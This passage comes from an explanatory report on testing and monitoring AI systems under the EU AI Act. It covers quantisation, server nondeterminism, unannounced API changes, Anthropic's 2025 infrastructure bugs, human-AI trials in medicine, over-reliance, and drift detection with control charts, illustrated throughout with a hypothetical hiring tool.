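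Preparing training and live data in the same way removes one source of skew. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a system for ranking job candidates that does this with a single versioned configuration. Live data can still be out of date, as *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out. For example, a nurse's renewed licence may not have reached the database when the tool scores the application. Providers can look for skew without labels by comparing the same record field by field across both pipelines, as *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes.

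### Compressed models

Companies that host models often save memory through quantisation, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. According to *Token Arena* (2026), 20 or more companies commonly host the same open-weight model, often in several versions, and they don't always disclose the quantisation.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compared a model with a compressed 4-bit version. The compressed version scored 0.7 percentage points lower on general knowledge, 0.6 higher on school mathematics and 3.0 lower on programming, where it solved five fewer of 164 problems. The loss on programming did not recur with a second model, so it may have been chance. Still, a good result on one task is weak evidence that compression will not reduce performance on another.

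As with scaffolds, an unchanged average can hide changes in individual results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) analysed 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, accuracy was exactly the same, but a median of 7.2% of answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, an older compressed model tested on 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

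Customers may struggle to notice that a model has been compressed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text from compressed models from text produced by the originals. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Same weights, different servers

Two servers can give different answers even with identical weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is about 1.008. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the total is exactly 1. The order can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests the server processes together.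 When two tokens (words or parts of words) are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of its response may then differ.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 hardware and batch configurations, always choosing the most likely token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, compared with about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit calculations, the variation almost disappeared.

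Changing the serving software can have larger effects, often because of hidden settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on five serving programs and a reference implementation. One reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama, one of the serving programs. Ollama penalised repetition by default, which disrupted the model's step-by-step working. Turning the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.7 points. For another model, scores on the same benchmark differed by only 0.09 points between programs.

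A limit on response length can harm performance even more. Verma raised one model's limit from 8 tokens to 1,024, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 0.08% to 93.2%. The lower limit had cut off every response. If a hiring tool asks the model to explain its reasoning before giving a score, a host that lowered the limit could cut off the score.

Different text doesn't always mean a different result, though. When Verma changed only the software for one part of the calculation, the text changed on 55% of 256 prompts, but accuracy was 90.2% with one version and 92.6% with the other. For the hiring tool, small numerical differences matter most near the cut-off. An applicant might score 71 on one server and 69 on another, and make the shortlist only on the first.

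### Changes that the supplier doesn't announce

A company that rents a model usually uses it through an API, an interface for sending requests to the supplier's servers. The supplier can change what runs on those servers without changing the model's name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 LLM API services for over four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year of observation. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models. The method detects a shift but not its cause or its effect on accuracy, and suppliers did not confirm the changes. Two of the suppliers contacted said they couldn't share details, and two did not reply.

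A later study provides firmer evidence for one case. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where a model was almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept declaring the old model's accuracy.

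The hiring company can reduce this risk by renting a fixed version, where the supplier offers one, and regularly scoring the same set of CVs. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the two companies, which the hiring company could also use to oblige the supplier to announce changes.

### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, gives an unusually detailed account of how three overlapping infrastructure bugs degraded the responses of the company's Claude models in August and early September.

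From 5 August, the first bug misrouted about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected more than others because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

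The second bug came from a configuration error made on 25 August on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai characters, or code might contain obvious errors. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

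A workaround for an earlier fault had been hiding the third bug. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the model's choices because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision, and they added the workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the third bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Even turning on debugging tools could change its behaviour. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic. It reversed the August change for all three, starting with Haiku on 4 September.

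Anthropic gives the share of affected requests only for the routing bug, so the total effect is unknown. Its evaluations did not capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The results were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

An average can easily hide such a bug. If misrouting had lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on the affected requests, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 points even in the worst hour. That is smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.5 points either way in the earlier example of a 1,000-case test. A test on correctly configured servers could not have detected the bug at all, which is why Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

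Similar problems recurred in 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes between March and April that made Claude Code worse but did not affect the API. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another, meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, kept clearing it on every later turn. The third was an instruction to keep responses short. Weeks of testing had found no problem with that instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

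### Checking inputs and referring uncertain cases

Infrastructure can also make a system more robust than its model, and Article 15 allows providers to use backups and fail-safe plans for this purpose. The simplest safeguard checks the input before the model receives it. In the earlier example, the parser misread 5% of CVs and the model scored 90% of the rest correctly, so the tool was right in 85.5% of cases. Suppose a check for missing text and impossible dates catches four of every five misread CVs, flags no others, and sends those it catches to a recruiter. Of every 100 CVs, the tool then decides 96 and gets 85.5 right, or about 89%.

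The tool can also abstain, referring the case to a person when the model is uncertain. Suppose the model makes 100 errors on 1,000 correctly read CVs, and the errors are concentrated where its confidence is lowest. There are 40 errors in the 100 least certain cases, 36 in the next 200, 14 in the next 200, and 10 in the remaining 500. The last column assumes that recruiters get 20% of the referred cases wrong.

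| Cases referred | Cases the tool decides | Errors among them | Error rate on decided cases | Total errors, including recruiters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 80 |
| 300 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 84 |
| 500 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 110 |

The model's accuracy is 90% in every row, so a model score doesn't reflect the benefit of abstention or the parser's errors. But a low error rate on decided cases doesn't mean the whole process works well. Total errors are lowest when the tool refers 100 cases, because beyond that it refers cases on which the model makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters do. The provider should therefore report the share of referred cases and, where possible, the error rate of the whole process.

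Abstention depends on confidence scores that separate likely errors from likely correct answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, referring 300 cases would leave about 70 errors among the other 700, so the error rate would still be 10%. A score that works on familiar CVs may also fail on unfamiliar ones, because a model can be confidently wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) investigates whether disagreement between a model and its compressed copy could be another warning sign. This is plausible because compression mostly harms answers the original model was already unsure about. But both versions learned from the same data, so they may make the same mistake.

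### When backups fail together

Shared mistakes limit any safeguard based on redundancy. Suppose the hiring company uses two checks for misread CVs, and each misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, both checks miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1% of the misread CVs. Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a file format that neither can handle. The shared cause makes both checks miss 2% of the misread CVs. The other misses, 8% for each check, are independent, so the combined rate is approximately

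0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0264

or about 2.6%. Adding a third check of the same quality would reduce the combined rate from 1% to 0.1% if all misses were independent. With the shared cause, it would fall only to about 2.05%, because all three checks fail on the same 2%. Replacing one check with a different kind, such as asking applicants to confirm their extracted work history, could help more than adding another similar one.

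More checks also produce more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of good CVs, and the tool sends recruiters any CV that either check flags, recruiters receive almost 10% of the good CVs (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%).

### Fallback and rollback

When a component fails altogether, the system needs a fallback, which could be a second server, a simple rule or a person. If the hiring tool's model doesn't respond, a safe rule would hold the application until the model is available again, while an unsafe one would treat the missing score as zero and reject the applicant. People can take over only if enough of them are available. A tool that scores 200,000 applicants a year handles about 550 a day. If recruiters spent five minutes on each application, a one-day outage would create about 46 hours of work for them.

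If a new release causes the fault, the provider can roll back to the previous version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, not the model alone. Otherwise the old model might run with a new prompt or parser, an untested combination. A provider that rents its model can restore an older version only if the supplier still offers it. Rolling back doesn't reverse decisions that employers have already made, so the provider also needs logs that identify the affected applicants.

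### Testing the safeguards

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* places checks of backup components and human fallback at the level of the process and the final product, not the model. It also recommends fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause failures under realistic conditions and observe how the system responds. Tests for the hiring tool could include the following.

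| Injected fault | Acceptable response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A CV whose columns the parser merges | The input check sends it to a recruiter | The tool scores the scrambled text |
| A model server that stops responding | Applications wait, or go to a recruiter | Missing scores count as zero |
| A smaller model behind the same name | Scores on the fixed set of CVs trigger an alert | Shortlists change without anyone noticing |
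| A release with a faulty prompt | Rollback restores the whole configuration | The old model runs with the new prompt |

Testers should run redundant checks on the same faulty files and count how many get past both. Measuring each check separately and multiplying their miss rates would give 1% in the example above, even if the true rate were 2.6%. A joint test on 1,000 misread CVs would probably reveal the difference, because about 26 would get past both checks instead of about 10.

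Fault injection covers only the failures that testers think to inject, and few would have thought of a bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes. Providers can supplement it with shadow deployment, which runs a new version on live inputs without using its outputs, and canary releases, which send the new version a small share of real traffic first. Neither method guarantees that bugs will be caught before they reach users, as the three bugs did in August 2025 even though Anthropic was already using canary releases.

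## Do test results hold when people use the system in practice?

A provider can test its model, software and safeguards without involving the people who will use the finished system, but those people can make the results better or worse. The most reliable way to measure their effect is a randomised study, in which chance decides who works with the system and who works without it. The two groups are alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the system is the likely cause.

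### Members of the public using medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Doctors had set the correct answers beforehand.

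When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the course of action about as well as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

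The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

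Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Their shorter lists probably explain part of the drop, because they had fewer chances to include a correct condition.

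Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

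The participants were not ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Current models would probably score higher when tested alone and might ask better questions about symptoms that users leave out. Bean and colleagues are unsure how much users would benefit from such an improvement.

### A trial of a whole screening workflow

Radiologists in Sweden did better with AI than without it. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard workflow, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

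| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new workflow as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more. They did so, but could not show that the workflow reduced interval cancers.

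Even a trial this large was too small for that, because interval cancers are so rare. If the two rates in the table were the true ones, a trial would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00155 + 0.00176) / (0.00176 − 0.00155)² ≈ 590,000

women in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That is 11 times as many as the Swedish trial had.

A reader test, in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of stored scans with and without the software, would have been much quicker. But such sets usually contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, and the readers know that no patient depends on their answer. The trial measured results at the normal rate of cancer and in the radiologists' ordinary work, including any cases where the software sent a scan to a single radiologist who missed the cancer. Following the women afterwards also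 revealed cancers missed at screening.

The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted with care, because many of the extra cancers found with AI might otherwise have surfaced more than two years later, or never. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers with AI than without (about 340 versus 260), but the number of interval cancers differed by only about 11. Early detection of the cancers that would have surfaced later could still save lives, but longer follow-up is needed to know.

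The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of helping radiologists read them. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial tested one product, Transpara 1.7.0. A hospital that installs a later version, or lets the software replace both radiologists, is using a setup the trial did not test.

### The Epic sepsis model

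Most evidence about deployed systems comes from observation without random assignment. One of the best-known cases is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US hospital software company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted. Every 15 minutes it calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can start treatment early.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined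 in the study, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom 12% had sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic and the Michigan team had labeled sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotics as an input, it could do well by detecting that staff already suspected sepsis, which is of little use to them. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

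Michigan's figure does not apply everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the same model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside validations. The lowest value is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest is as good as the developer's best result.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which learns from each hospital's own records. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the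 model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer among its patients (1.8% vs. 6.4%).

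Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis patients the model caught, because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had a particular blood test. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without that test. At Michigan, the excluded patients were 30% of all sepsis patients. If the hospital counts them as missed, the model caught 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis patients. A provider that declared 60% would be describing the model's performance only on patients it could score, but doctors have to treat the others too.

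A system's alerts can also change the labels used to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A false alarm could prompt a doctor to order both, and the alarm might then count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the second version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, which would have been difficult without a comparison group. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

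### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was over 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle deliver a result in under ten minutes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and nurses who photographed patients' eyes could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics to find out how the system fitted into their work.

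As a sensible safeguard, the developers had designed the model to reject poor photographs instead of guessing. But *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that nurses, who had dozens of patients an hour to see, often took photographs in bad light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses also had to send images over slow internet connections, and one reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

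A model test that leaves out rejected images would miss most of this. Suppose a model finds 91% of disease in the photographs it accepts but rejects 20% of all photographs, and disease is equally common in both groups. It then finds about 73% of all disease at the first appointment. Finding disease in patients whose photographs were rejected depends on whether they can take time off work for a second appointment. In response to what they saw, the researchers had eye specialists review each rejected image and the patient's records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

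*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported good accuracy in an analysis of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, with almost equal specificity. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, before MIT Technology Review described the clinics' difficulties, so it doesn't show that the system improved after that report. A system can read images as well as a specialist and still fit badly into a clinic. The researchers also excluded patients whose eyes the nurses could not photograph, and had no randomised comparison group, so the results don't establish how many more people kept their sight.

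### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recall records cover far more products than any field study, but in much less detail. In the US, most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a prospective test on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the US regulator's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

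*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar set of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but this link was weaker and quite uncertain after adjustment for other characteristics. Products combining hardware and software were recalled much more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), so some recalls may have had nothing to do with the model.

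Problems with how people used the device were the most common type among the 43 recalled devices, affecting 12 of them. Software faults affected 11 and unexpected outputs 10. These numbers are too small to rank the causes, but they suggest that problems in use matter to regulators as well as researchers.

A low recall rate is weak evidence that a device is accurate, because wrong outputs can be harder to notice than broken parts. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "no tumour" result, for example, may never learn of the error. Recalls therefore show some failures but don't measure the error rate.

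### Relying on AI too much or too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy of a person and a tool together is

p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the tool's accuracy, a is the share of its correct results that the person accepts, and r is the share of its wrong results that the person rejects.

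Suppose the hiring tool gets 900 of 1,000 applicants right, and recruiters overrule 5% of its correct results and 40% of its wrong ones. They introduce 45 errors and fix 40, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If the tool got 980 right and recruiters still overruled 5% of its correct results, they would introduce 49 errors, which is more than the 20 they could fix. Their review might still be worthwhile if the errors they caught were the most harmful ones, because accuracy doesn't measure how harmful each error is.

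*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants who overruled it were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. More detailed advice and explanations raised the share of cases in which participants relied on the advice appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%. This was almost entirely because they agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right, and not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

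Over-reliance on AI can be severe when its advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so these figures don't carry over directly to clinics. A model test would not detect the effect, because it counts each wrong suggestion as one error whether or not the radiologist would have caught it.

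A good model may not improve results if people rely on it too little. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

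Both errors can be rare. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from AI and, when they had been right, followed it into an error 1.7% of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and another gave the correct one, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, so a second AI is not always a useful check on the first. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its output, but they may also have ignored good advice.

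Evidence from law is also encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. The tool alone did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement they checked, and reviewers using the tool generally did better than both. They caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

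*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Whether AI helps depends on its accuracy, how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and how the person combines the two. A recruiter who has read only the same CV as the hiring tool may have little to add, but one who has also spoken to the applicant has information the tool lacks and is more likely to improve on its score.

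### Is the operator part of the system?

The hiring tool's intended purpose is to help a recruiter choose whom to invite, even though the recruiter is not a component of the tool. A provider that never tests the tool with recruiters has little evidence that it serves this purpose, or that its design allows the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

Providers can fairly object that they don't employ the recruiters. One customer may train its staff well while another gives them ten seconds per CV, so the same tool would produce different results. Customers' scanners and file formats vary too, and the provider can handle both problems by stating the conditions under which a figure applies. It could declare the accuracy of the tool's own outputs, and separately report what typical recruiters achieved with it, how much training they had and how long they took. For a medical chatbot, even the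 accuracy of the outputs depends on the user, who decides which symptoms to mention.

The interface also limits what an operator can correct. In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 80 of 100 suitable applicants along with 90 unsuitable ones. Recruiters who see only the shortlist can remove the unsuitable applicants but can't recover the 20 suitable ones the tool rejected. The sensitivity of the whole process therefore can't exceed 80%, and it falls further if recruiters reject any of the suitable applicants on the shortlist. Showing recruiters a random sample of rejected applicants would at least let the company estimate how many suitable people the tool misses.

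### Time and cost

The mammography trial began recruiting in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. Few software companies will leave a product unchanged for that long. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US to registered trials, and only three to trials that evaluated outcomes such as death or serious illness. Their search relied on links in the regulator's documents, so it may have missed trials that started after authorisation. They blame the shortage of trials partly on incentives, because investors reward a company for reaching the market, insurers may pay for a device whether or not it improves health, and a trial across many hospitals is expensive to organise.

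Randomised studies can be faster than this. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors, software and researchers would have cost much more. This was possible because they used written scenarios, which left out real illness. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a more realistic setting, in which doctors received suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. It also reports signs of over-reliance.

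The hiring company could run a similar test before release. It would randomly assign recruiters to assess the same labelled CVs with or without the tool, including some CVs the tool is known to score wrongly. Recruiters with the tool would record an opinion before seeing the score, so the company could count how often the tool corrected them and how often it misled them. The test would take weeks, but recruiters who know they are taking part may be more careful than they would be after a year of routine use. To cover routine use, the company could randomise the order in which customers receive the tool and compare those who have it with those still waiting. This comparison would need enough customers and an agreed way to judge the people they invite.

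## How is performance drift detected?

The most direct way to detect performance drift after release is to keep comparing the system's outputs with the correct answers. But correct answers often arrive late or not at all, so providers also look for indirect signs, such as changes in the inputs.

### Three kinds of change

X is the input, here a CV and a job description, and Y is the correct answer, here whether the applicant is suitable. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) how often each answer is the correct one, and P(Y|X) how likely each answer is for a given input. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) uses this notation to define three kinds of change.

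| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example from the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | An employer that mostly hired engineers starts to hire nurses |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | A new job site sends many unqualified applicants, and the suitable share falls from 10% to 5% |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | The employer starts to value a skill that the job description doesn't mention, so some CVs that used to be suitable no longer are |

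In practice these changes overlap. If the suitable share halves, for example, the mix of CVs usually changes too.

A change in the inputs reduces accuracy only if the system handles the new mix less well. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of engineers and 80% of nurses. If 20% of applicants are nurses, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. If 60% are nurses, its accuracy falls to 86%, although it treats each applicant as before. If the tool were equally accurate for both professions, the shift would not affect its overall accuracy. Under concept drift, by contrast, the CVs and the tool's scores can look normal while more and more of the scores are wrong.

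Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend two separate tests. One looks for a change in the data. The other looks for a fall in performance larger than a tolerance τ set in advance:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance now. If the hiring company declared an accuracy of 90% and set τ at 3 percentage points, it would look for evidence that accuracy had fallen below 87%. If it used only the first test, it might rebuild a tool that was still working well.

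### Tracking errors when labels are available

Suppose specialists label 100 recent CVs every week without seeing the tool's scores, and the tool's normal error rate is 10%. The simplest way to track the weekly results is a control chart, a method from manufacturing. It plots each week's error rate against limits that are usually three standard errors from the normal rate. Here the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 3 percentage points, so the upper limit is 19%.

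The chart quickly shows a sudden collapse in performance, but it compares each week with the limit separately. If the true error rate rose to 13%, only about 3% of weeks would exceed the limit, so the company could wait months for an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

In this formula, x_t is the deviation in week t, measured in standard errors, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long run of good weeks doesn't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit h.

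To detect a shift of size δ, the usual choice is k = δ/2, which is the default in JMP, a statistics program. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of University of the Aegean lecture slides, explains that among charts with the same false alarm rate, the one with this k detects the shift soonest. The hiring company wants to detect a rise from 10% to 13%, which is one standard error, so it sets k at 0.5. It sets h at 4.

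| Week | Error rate | x_t | Calculation | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 13% | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | −1 | 0.5 − 1 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 13% | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 16% | 2 | 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 13% | 1 | 2.0 + 1 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 13% | 1 | 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 16% | 2 | 3.0 + 2 − 0.5 | 4.5 |

The alarm sounds in week 8, although no single week comes near the control chart's limit of 19%. A higher alarm threshold, h, would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

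The same chart can follow sensitivity or any other measure. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to the sensitivity of a cancer detection model over 200 simulated batches of 1,000 cases. The chart detected a permanent drop after a short delay, with few false alarms. Few clinics could match those conditions, because they would have to collect and label 1,000 cases for each point on the chart.

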